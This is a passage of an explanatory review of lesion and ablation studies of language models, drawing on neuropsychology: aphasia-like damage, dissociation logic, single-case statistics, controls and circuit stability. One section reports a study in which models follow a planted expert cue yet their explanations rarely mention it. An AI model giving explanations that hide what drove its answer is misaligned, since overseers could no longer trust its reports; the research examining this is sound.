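This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about the same size as the effect of making a lesion one step more severe. It is also hard to see in any single lesion. Given one lesion's symptoms, a classifier correctly identified whether the damage was to attention or to the feed-forward part about 55% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. In a check on Gemma, lesions to an attention matrix and to a feed-forward matrix differed by 17.3 points on average, but two lesions to the same matrix that zeroed different random weights differed by 13.5. A researcher who had made only one lesion of each kind could easily have mistaken the effect of which weights were zeroed for a difference between attention and feed-forward layers.

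The result is closer to an association, in which both kinds of damage cause much the same symptoms in slightly different proportions, than to the dissociation the researchers report. A strict double dissociation would require attention lesions to do more harm than feed-forward lesions on at least one ability, but feed-forward lesions did more harm in all eight of the largest differences they list. The researchers also conclude that attention damage disproportionately impairs fluency, yet false starts, a fluency symptom, were about a point more common after feed-forward lesions.

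To match the amount of damage, the researchers paired feed-forward lesions with attention lesions that caused a similar number of symptoms. The distance between the profiles was still 4.6 points, so unequal damage doesn't explain the difference. They also compared their lesions with random ones of the same size. Removing one attention matrix from the first 13 layers of Gemma shortened its average answer by about 90%, while removing the same number of weights at random made almost no difference.

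On the prompts that asked for connected text, symptoms such as repetition and drifting off topic had an average rate of 33.4% in the lesioned models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Most of these symptoms therefore had nothing to do with the lesions, but a reader who saw only the lesioned models' symptoms would have blamed the damage for nearly all of them. Subtracting the intact models' rates left the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions about the same.

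### Where in the model the damage is

Lesions in early layers had the largest effects, and lesions more than about 70% of the way through a model caused almost no symptoms. Missing function words and oversimplified sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning also peaked in the first half. False starts and errors that resemble slips of sound peaked about 60% of the way through.

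The evidence that this is a double dissociation between early and later layers is weak. The researchers rescaled each symptom's rate to its own minimum and maximum, which shows where the symptom peaks but hides how rare it is. Phonological symptoms had an average rate of only 0.2%. The researchers present the depth results as hypotheses for future work. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

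The researchers describe a lesion profile as a controlled stress test of the model, not as evidence of what a component normally does. If a model starts repeating "the, the, the" after a feed-forward lesion, the remaining layers may be reacting to abnormal input, so it doesn't follow that the missing part normally prevents repetition. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the weights with their average instead of zero, but the average was so close to zero that the two lesions were almost the same. The check therefore does little to rule out a reaction to abnormal input.

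They also compared the models with people. Earlier studies had reported that lesioned language models reproduce recognised types of aphasia, and some lesions here produced symptoms closer to one type than another. But the symptoms rarely came in the same combinations as they do in patients. When experts scored a smaller set of texts, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a classic syndrome, compared with none of the 255 from models.

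### Lesions that imitate Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out function words. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that would make a model produce either pattern.

The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of aphasia patients and healthy people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It gives the probability that a text is healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, either of two milder types grouped together, or a kind of scrambled text that only machines produce. It labelled 83% of unseen transcripts correctly.

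They then gave a model one of the two tasks, switched off each attention head on its own, and ranked the heads by how Broca-like the answer became. They switched off heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier's probability for Broca's aphasia passed 0.5. Finally, they restored every head they could without the probability falling back to 0.5. They did the same for Wernicke's aphasia.

Across 11 models and two tasks, the search succeeded in 15 of 22 cases for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. With 101 of its 1,600 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me" for the story of Cinderella. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers. But some successes are doubtful. For example, Pythia-6.9B's Broca-like answer about the sandwich was "You have to ask for it!", which is short but grammatical.

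The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions had many heads in common. Two lesions that remove *a* and *b* heads at random from a model with *N* heads share *ab*/*N* on average. For *Cinderella*, the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions of Llama-2-13B-chat removed 101 and 109 heads, so chance would give an overlap of about seven. In the 13 cases where both searches succeeded, the lesions shared 517 heads in total, three times as many as expected by chance. Typically, just over half of the smaller lesion's heads were also in the larger one. Heads that made an answer more Broca-like when switched off individually usually made it more Wernicke-like too (a median rank correlation of 0.93).

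The overlap in heads points to an association, and the researchers conclude that the two types are entangled in the model, although the different labels suggest a double dissociation, with one lesion impairing grammar and the other meaning. Many of the shared heads may also be needed for any coherent answer, while the heads that aren't shared may affect only how the answer goes wrong. The study didn't check whether speaking grammatically and making sense are equally difficult, so one breakdown may also take more damage to produce than the other.

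### A lesion found on one task

The most important test checked whether each lesion had the same effect on other prompts. The researchers gave each lesioned model the other story-like task and five more prompts that called for connected text. The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers.

The lesions still did general harm on other tasks, although the specific symptom that gave each lesion its name did not carry over. A typical lesioned model showed 2.7 of 19 aphasia features in each answer to the five new prompts, compared with none for a typical intact model. It also answered 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact model.

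In another experiment in the same study, the researchers added a "steering" direction to the intact model's activations instead of removing heads. They calculated this direction by subtracting the average activation on healthy transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts. In the models where they compared the two methods, steering produced the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while lesions did so in 1 of 139. The lesions therefore probably didn't fail because the new prompts couldn't bring out the two types of aphasia, or because the classifier couldn't recognise them there.

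A better explanation is how the researchers chose the lesions. They searched many sets of heads and kept one that pushed a particular answer over a threshold. Nothing in this search favored heads that affect grammar in general over heads that happened to affect that answer. Restoring a single head also usually undid the effect, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13% resembled healthy speech.

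A researcher who stopped after *Cinderella* could have reported a set of "grammar heads" in Llama, supported by a striking example and a classifier's score, but the claim would have been true of only one answer. A lesion shown on one task is a worked example. Its effect on that task is poor evidence of what the removed components do on other tasks, especially if the researcher used the same task to choose them. Before naming components after an ability, researchers should test the lesion on other tasks that need the ability and were not used to choose the components.

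### A missing stage in place of a lesion

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) draws on an influential theory of how people name pictures. According to the theory, people first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. Saying "dog" for a picture of a cat suggests a failure at the first stage, and saying "mat" suggests a failure at the second. But researchers defined the stages partly by these errors, so the errors are not independent evidence that the stages are separate.

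LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model, can name pictures, but it has no stage for assembling sounds because it builds words from fragments of spelling. Yang and colleagues reasoned that damaging the model should cause errors of meaning on the same pictures as in patients. They expected no such match for errors that depend on sound, because the model lacks whatever makes a picture prone to those errors in patients.

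The researchers compared the model with 88 people who had chronic aphasia after a stroke, using 175 pictures from a standard naming test. They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by random noise, varying both the strength of the noise and the share of the layer affected, with 50 random versions of each lesion. This produced about 37 million naming attempts. For each type of response, they then calculated the correlation across pictures between how often the patients gave it and how often the damaged model did.

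| Response to a picture of a cat | Expected to match patients? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("cat") | Yes | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word ("pen") | Yes | 0.44 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound ("rat") | Yes | 0.41 |
| Similar-sounding nonword ("cag") | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning ("dog") | Yes | 0.32 |
| Similar-sounding word ("mat") | No | 0.11 |
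| Nonword that sounds quite different ("florp") | No | 0.08 |

All six clear predictions came out as expected. Errors of meaning were less common than similar-sounding words (2.7% versus 6.3%) but matched the patients better, so rarity doesn't explain the pattern. The match depended on damaging the model, since the correlation for correct responses was only 0.13 before any damage.

This is a single dissociation, because Yang and colleagues didn't have the reverse case, a system that can assemble sounds but can't choose words by meaning. They checked the frequency of the errors but didn't match the difficulty of the two stages.

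The contrast is also less clear because the confidence interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps with the one for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26). In the layer-by-layer analysis, the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27 at layer 19, although this was the highest of 40 layers. The result for similar-sounding nonwords is also hard to reconcile with the two-stage theory, which attributes these errors to the stage that LLaVA lacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak word meanings make both patients and the model more likely to produce nonwords for some pictures. This may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

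When a model is built without a component, researchers have no intact version to compare it with, as they would after an ablation. LLaVA also differs from a person in many ways besides lacking a stage for sounds. Yang and colleagues propose adding such a stage to see whether the missing match appears, which would be a much stronger test. So far the contrast between meaning and sound comes from one model. Four smaller models also tended to do worse on the pictures that patients found difficult, but the researchers say those runs can't show whether the contrast itself depends on a model's size or design.

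In an earlier study, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, many of the same researchers (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used patient data to predict the location of a person's brain lesion from their errors. They applied this method to the errors of damaged versions of LLaVA and compared each predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The predicted lesion matched those patients' lesions better than it matched those of five random patients for 67% of the model lesions on picture naming and 68% on sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance.

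This is an association between error patterns, and the comparison didn't match the two tasks for difficulty. It also provides little evidence about LLaVA's parts. The method uses patient data to predict brain lesions from errors, so it should predict a lesion like the patients' for any similar set of errors, even an invented one. Running the same analysis on made-up error profiles would show how much of the match comes from LLaVA. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of sound were much rarer in LLaVA than in patients, which fits Yang and colleagues' later finding.

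### Separate circuits for grammar and reasoning

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain processes language in different regions from those it uses for reasoning, though others dispute this. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, and five "functional" tasks, which use language for something else. Completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" is a formal task, while IOI, naming capitals and choosing a later year are functional.

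For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with everything else ablated. They replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet", rather than setting it to zero. They criticised earlier work that located a "language network" by finding neurons that respond differently to sentences and to lists of nonwords, and then set those neurons to zero. A few neurons in a language model have activity up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. This kind of search tends to select them, and setting them to zero could damage everything the model does.

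Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in two ways. One was overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The other was to run one task's circuit on a different task and calculate

F = (score of the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (score of the intact model − score on the altered prompt).

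A value of 1 means that the circuit does the other task as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it is no help. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Performance on the other task (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit runs |

The overlaps don't support a single network for grammar, because two formal tasks share only slightly more of their circuits than a formal and a functional task do. For comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43.

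Formal circuits perform better on other formal tasks than functional circuits do, and functional circuits perform better on other functional tasks. This has the form of a double dissociation, and it was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But it is weak, because performance even on the "spared" tasks is only 11% to 14% of the model's normal level. A patient who had lost nearly nine tenths of one ability and almost all of another would not be good evidence for separate systems.

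Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that the models do well and measured each score relative to the intact model's, but they didn't match the tasks for difficulty. The circuits ranged from 0.7% of a model's connections for verb agreement to 3% for a task about the colours of objects, and some of the largest also performed best on tasks other than their own. Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, so damage to an MLP could produce a resource artefact.

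## Telling a real effect from chance and from the choice of method

Two lesions to the same matrix in Gemma caused different symptoms just because they zeroed different random weights. An ablation's effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect arbitrary ablations have. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with patients, because healthy people also vary in how well they read and remember. They developed tests for comparing one person with a small group, and a researcher can use the same tests on one ablation.

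### One case against a small group

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and the score of the right answer falls by 0.22. Ablating other heads lowers it by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. (These figures are invented.) The head's effect is 2.4 standard deviations above that average. If effects follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, the probability of a gap at least that large in either direction is 0.016.

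But the researcher has only estimates of the mean and standard deviation, from *n* control ablations. If the true variance is σ², the control mean has variance σ²/*n*, so the gap between one new ablation and the control mean has variance σ² + σ²/*n*, or σ²(*n* + 1)/*n*. In small samples the estimated standard deviation *s* is also more often too low than too high, which makes the case look more unusual than it is. Crawford and Howell introduced neuropsychologists to a test that allows for both problems in 1998:

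t = (case − control mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)).

The researcher compares this value to a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does, especially when *n* is small.

| Control ablations | t | Two-tailed p | One-tailed p | Smallest possible p from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19 | 0.09 | 0.047 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 2.34 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
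| 100 | 2.39 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

A two-tailed test counts unusually small effects as well as unusually large ones. The *singcar vignette*, Rittmo and McIntosh's guide to a statistics package, says that neuropsychologists commonly use one tail because they are looking for abnormally low scores. The one-tailed p also estimates the share of the control population that is more extreme than the case. With 20 controls, about 1.5% of ablations like the controls should do more harm than this one. With five controls, p is below the customary 0.05 in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed test, so the researcher has to choose between the tests before seeing the result.

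Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five t-tests that their colleagues were using to compare a case with controls. Three were the same test, which gave false positives even more often than treating the 2.4 as a z score would. Dividing by the standard error of the control mean, s/√n, is one mistake of this kind. With 20 controls, it would give a t of 10.7. But this tests whether the average control effect could be 0.22, not whether a single control could reach it. By the same test, an ablation effect of 0.125 would also be significant, although about 31% of controls would exceed it.

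Adding controls improves the estimates but doesn't make the case any more unusual. Even with unlimited controls, t in the example would rise only to 2.4. If the heads involved in a mechanism have effects that average two standard deviations above the controls' and vary just as much, a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level would miss nearly half of them, however many controls the researcher used. A head that fails the test may therefore still be part of the mechanism. McIntosh notes in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology* that neuropsychologists have paid far less attention to such misses than to false positives.

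The test also assumes that the controls' effects follow a normal distribution. Ablation effects may be far from normal, since a few components often matter much more than the rest. In simulations from *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, control scores that were skewed and heavy-tailed raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to as much as 9.96% for Crawford and Howell's test and 14.31% for z scores.

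A safer method uses only the order of the effects. If the head is no different from the *n* controls, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(*n* + 1). If *k* controls have an effect at least as large as the head's, the one-tailed p is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With five controls, the smallest possible p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The t-test gives a one-tailed p of 0.047, but only because it assumes the effects are normally distributed.

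Ranking ignores how far an effect exceeds the controls, so an effect of 2.2 that beats every control gets the same p-value as an effect of 0.22 that does. It also needs at least 19 controls to reach p = 0.05 and 999 to reach p = 0.001. Running that many controls is often manageable with a model, though it would be daunting with human subjects. Whichever test the researcher uses, they must not have picked the head for its large effect, because the strongest head in a model will always rank first.

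### Why a dissociation needs its own test

Suppose the same head lowers the score by 0.17 on another task, where the 20 controls again average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then t is 1.37 and the two-tailed p is about 0.19. The two effects differ by only 0.05, and neither test shows whether a difference of that size is unusual. These results therefore don't justify reporting that the head matters for the first task and not for the other.

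If both tasks use the same units, the test for the difference is

t = [(case₁ − mean₁) − (case₂ − mean₂)] / √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂) × (n + 1)/n],

where *r* is the correlation between the controls' effects on the two tasks. If *r* is 0.5, t is 0.98 and p is about 0.34, so the difference is unremarkable. If *r* is 0.95, nearly every control ablation harms the two tasks about equally. The same difference of 0.05 then gives a t of 3.09 and a p of about 0.006. The controls therefore have to do both tasks, or the researcher can't know how unusual the gap is.

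The *singcar vignette* includes data from a real patient, D.F., who has trouble recognising objects by sight. She and 28 controls took part in a study of an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects usually feels heavier. Her illusion was abnormally weak when she had visual cues to size (one-tailed p = 0.048), but not when she had cues from touch and movement. The difference between the two conditions was not abnormal (two-tailed p = 0.32), so this pattern does not establish a dissociation.

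In simulations of patients with equal deficits on two tasks, *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) found that conventional criteria very often detected a dissociation that wasn't there. Testing the difference between the two scores can also mislead. If the tasks use different units, the researcher first has to convert each score to standard deviations, and the usual test for such scores gives too many false positives when both deficits are extreme. The false positive rate reached 35% in one simulation with deficits of eight standard deviations. Ablations risk the same problem because they can easily ruin a model's performance on everything. A Bayesian version of the test kept the rate close to 5% with deficits of six standard deviations.

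### Patient D.F. and healthy controls

Carbon monoxide poisoning left the patient D.F. unable to recognise everyday objects, yet she seemed perfectly able to grasp them. Mel Goodale and David Milner used this dissociation to support the theory that the brain processes vision in two streams, one for recognition and one for guiding action. But researchers had drawn conclusions about D.F. without comparing her with healthy people of her age, as Jarrett reports in *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing* (2012).

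*20 years later* (Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath, 2012) compared D.F. with 20 healthy women on the three original tests, each of which paired a judgement with an action. For example, a participant showed the width of a wooden block with finger and thumb and then picked it up, or indicated the angle of a slot and then posted a card through it. Compared with these women, D.F. was severely impaired at reaching and grasping too, although she was still much worse at recognition.

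So the evidence now is that D.F. lost more of her visual recognition than of her visually guided movement, not that she lost one and kept the other. A single shared resource could explain this partial difference more easily than a complete one, if the recognition tasks demand more of it. Himmelbach and colleagues concluded that D.F.'s case on its own "does not provide firm grounds" for the two-stream interpretation. *Still holding after all these years* defends the dissociation and describes her visually guided behaviour as relatively normal. The two sides may partly be making different comparisons, since D.F.'s movements could be poor compared with those of healthy people but good compared with her own recognition.

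In the Scientific American article *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients*, Himmelbach says that findings from single cases are especially hard to replicate because another group is unlikely to find a patient with nearly the same characteristics. Researchers who study models can run as many control ablations as they like, but it is hard to decide which ones are a fair comparison.

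### What serves as a control in a model

Random components are the obvious control, but they should resemble the component of interest. Damage to early layers usually does the most harm, so an early head would seem unusually important compared with heads from the whole model, even if it were typical of its layer. Scattered weights are an even weaker control, since removing them from Gemma made almost no difference. The large effect of removing an attention matrix shows that a whole matrix matters more than scattered weights, but not that this matrix matters more than another.

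Another test uses unrelated prompts to check whether the component matters for everything. If ablating a supposed "capital city" head harms the model's predictions on a sentence about cooking as much as on prompts about capitals, the head is mislabeled. In activation patching, the copied activations can also come from an unrelated prompt. If they change the answer as much as the activations of interest do, the change doesn't depend on what the activations represent.

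*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but at most 6.4% of their explanations attributed the answer to the expert. An explanation could still depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the models' activations.

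In one intervention, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189. So almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option they represented.

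In early work on a different cue, the 24 most important of 476 components accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components from the same layers. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence instead, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

Another intervention removed a direction, which is a combination of activations that encodes some piece of information. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted which option the cue named with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Removing it shifted the model's predictions by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was still reliably different from zero, and it was larger than the effect of removing random directions with the same statistical shape as the model's activations. A researcher who used only these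 random controls would have gotten a positive result.

Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels that recorded which option each cue named and fitted a new direction in the same way. The new direction contained no information about the cue, yet removing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Under a rule set before the test, the upper confidence limit on this share had to be below 50% for the result to count as specific to the cue, so it did not count. Fitting a direction evidently captures properties of the activations that affect the explanation but are unrelated to the cue.

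A control also has to change the model's activations by about as much as the intervention does. Giving two directions the same length doesn't guarantee this. If an activation is (3, 0.1), removing the component along (1, 0) changes it by 3, while removing the component along (0, 1) changes it by 0.1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so size doesn't explain why the shuffled-label edits had so much effect.

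The size of the edit may well explain the study's one positive result. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue direction's value with its value under a different cue passed the criterion, but this edit was roughly three times as large as the shuffled-label control and twelve times as large as the random one. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the effect might not have depended on the named option. Removing the direction in this model had a reliable effect on a preliminary set of questions, but it disappeared on the test questions.

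From the failed controls, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the explanations might use it through a route these interventions missed. The results are also averages over many questions, so they don't show what happened on any one prompt.

A worked example needs controls on its own prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". A specific answer like this is less likely to occur by chance than a drop in score, but it may be more likely than it seems, because merely inhibiting the Dallas features also made Haiku name the capitals of other states. Inserting equally strong features unrelated to California would show how often Haiku answers "Sacramento" anyway.

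### Thousands of analyses of one task

A result that is not due to chance can still depend on how the researcher tested for it. H.M., a patient who could not form new long-term memories of events, also had trouble learning the layout of buildings, but Himmelbach pointed out to Scientific American that he eventually learned his way around the house he lived in. He did badly with limited time and few repetitions, and better when he could repeat the same thing over a long period. A short test would therefore have suggested a more complete loss than his life at home did.

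To find a circuit in a language model, a researcher has to make many such choices, including how to score each connection, what to replace ablated activity with, how to measure whether the circuit still does the task, and how small the circuit should be. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried thousands of combinations of these choices on one task, IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published work. Mahale was concerned with regulation. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, and a circuit is poor documentation if another competent analyst would have found a different one.

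Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the plan before running the analyses. The study covered 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about where in the model the circuit mainly lies and how large it is.

These claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the analyses, placed a large, "distributed" circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, placed a small, "sparse" circuit in the late layers, so someone who ran only one analysis could have published either claim.

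Some of this disagreement is only about the circuits' size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A claim that mentions size will differ between a small circuit and a large one even if the large one contains the small one. Mahale therefore also compared claims about layers alone, and then compared them only between circuits with the same number of connections.

| Pairs of analyses | Content of the claim | Pairs with different claims |
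|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | Layers only | 38.2% |

The 27.1% figure is the fairest measure of disagreement about where the circuit is, and it is lower than the figure for random circuits, so the search does find something. But it averages over large and small circuits, which had very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is not evidence of a shared finding. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, the full claims differed in 34% to 58% of same-size pairs.

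If different circuits still carried out the same computation, they should get the same sentences right and wrong. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The 73.2% probably overstates how often two careful researchers would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were correct about 51% of the time. Few people would publish such a circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 does the task. One measure of success rejected almost no circuits, so it accounts for 52% of the claims even though Mahale used it in only a quarter of the analyses. Researchers also don't choose their settings at random from a grid.

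The effect of each choice is perhaps more useful to know than the total. Using the same measure of success reduced the disagreement by 13.8 percentage points, more than fixing any other single choice in the plan, while using the same random sample of prompts reduced it by less than 0.1 points. A researcher could therefore have repeated the analysis on new samples, reached the same claim each time and become confident in it, while a colleague using a different measure of success reached the opposite conclusion.

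Mahale suggests that anyone who makes a claim of this kind should list the defensible analyses and report what share of them support it. The loosest of the study's three standards requires a share of at least 80%, but 41.1% of the analyses supported the most common claim. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M has not yet been run.

### How much two circuits overlap

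Mahale's circuits are for a whole task, whereas a worked example concerns one prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied both in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For single prompts, they measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by intervening on that connection alone. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. If the mean were 0.10, effects of 0.05 and 0.15 on some prompts would not be unusual. Because each score is exact for its prompt, this variation comes from real differences in how much the connection matters from prompt to prompt, not from measurement error.

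Measuring effects exactly is slow, so researchers often estimate them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change. The standard deviation of one widely used estimate was often larger than its mean. An analysis of one prompt that relies on such estimates may be wrong even about that prompt.

For whole tasks, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each sample to find a circuit. The average overlap between two circuits, calculated as Hanna and colleagues did, was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones, perhaps because a sample with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original prompts.

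Resampling the prompts changed these circuits considerably but hardly affected Mahale's claims, probably both because the methods differed and because Mahale's claims were much less detailed. A quarter of a circuit's connections can be replaced while the circuit still lies mainly in the early layers. The stability of a finding therefore depends partly on how detailed the claim is.

Changing the method could produce two circuits with almost nothing in common. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues report circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one (an overlap of 0.07). But each circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither was a good account of the model. The result is more worrying for a task that requires choosing a later year, where circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only three, although each disagreed with the model on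 only about 20% of prompts.

Even the rule for comparing circuits can create an overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the circuits in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They ranked each model's attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them. The two top-ten lists overlapped by 0.666 on average, or about eight heads in common.

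However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits themselves, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

An overlap also needs to be compared with what random selection would produce. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the two models had an overlap of 0.163, but random selection weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. Extracting circuits from the same model twice gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, close to the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the sparse model, though, random sets of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. A fixed threshold is a poor test of stability if random sets come that close to it.

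Sheng and Fu also found results that were less sensitive to method. The circuits for proofs that combined several rules included components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing those components from the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. All these results concern whole tasks, and artificial ones, but they suggest that a claim about what a group of components contributes can be sound even when a list of the most important heads is unsound.

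The attribution graph of a single prompt also depends on choices, including how to train the substitute network, how much to prune and how to group the features. None of these studies redrew one prompt's graph with different choices. The Dallas example has held up under one change of method, since Arora and colleagues found matching groups of components using neurons instead of features. But they also studied Llama instead of Haiku, so a mismatch could have been due to either the model or the method.

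## Repeating the analysis on other prompts

A worked example can mislead because of the method or because of the prompt. To check whether the prompt is responsible, a researcher can apply the same method to more prompts, but must then decide how to combine the results. Most circuit studies average over many prompts and report one circuit for the whole task. Neuropsychologists have often averaged over patients similarly, and in the 1980s some of their colleagues argued that this was a mistake.

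### The dispute over averaging

Caramazza and McCloskey (1988), in *The case for single-patient studies*, opposed drawing conclusions from the average scores of a group of patients. If healthy people share the same cognitive organisation, averaging their scores gives a better estimate of how that organisation performs. But brain damage differs between patients, and the researcher doesn't know beforehand what each patient has lost. As Schwartz and Dell explain in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (2010), the standard objection is that a group's mean may describe few or none of its members.

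Suppose five patients can read 90% of familiar words and 10% of invented ones, and five others do the reverse. The mean across all ten is 50% for both kinds of word. That mean suggests a moderate difficulty with all reading, which none of the patients has, and it hides a double dissociation.

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the claim that only single patients can support conclusions about normal minds. They thought arguing over groups and single cases was unproductive, and that it was more useful to ask how best to form abstractions that matter to cognitive theory. Their example was agrammatism, the label for ungrammatical speech after brain damage. Their question applies to single-patient studies too, because a patient's score on a reading test is an average over many words, and anyone who reports it has decided that the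 differences between those words can be ignored.

Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, went further and argued that groups are the best way to study modularity. They also wanted researchers to use several methods and different populations to test whether patients' brains had reorganised, so that they would check transparency instead of assuming it. McCloskey replied the same year by asking what researchers gain by combining patients' results if they have to look at each patient's results anyway.

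The same objection applies to a task's circuit if it was found by averaging over prompts. Suppose component A has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, while component B does the reverse. Both effects average 0.5, so both components could end up in the published circuit, although the model never uses them together. This problem is much easier to fix in a model, because the researcher can analyse each prompt separately.

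### Comparing patients without averaging them

A case series is a compromise between studying one patient and averaging over a group. The researcher gives several patients the same tests and keeps each patient's results separate. Schwartz and Dell add that the purpose is to explain how and why the patients differ, which usually takes ten or more patients. Nickels and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any set of single-case studies that share the same tasks and materials.

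Schwartz and Dell reply to McCloskey that some predictions are about trends, which only appear when researchers analyse patients together. One example is a prediction about naming errors that Nickels and Howard tested. It came from a model with the two stages described earlier, choosing a word and then assembling its sounds. For a picture of a cat, "dog" is an error of meaning, while errors of sound can be real words ("mat") or nonwords ("cag"). Nickels and Howard examined damaged versions of the model and found that it predicted a correlation: patients who made a larger proportion of errors of meaning should also produce more real words among their errors of sound. Testing this takes a group of patients, because each patient provides only one data point. Nickels and Howard did not find the correlation in their series of patients.

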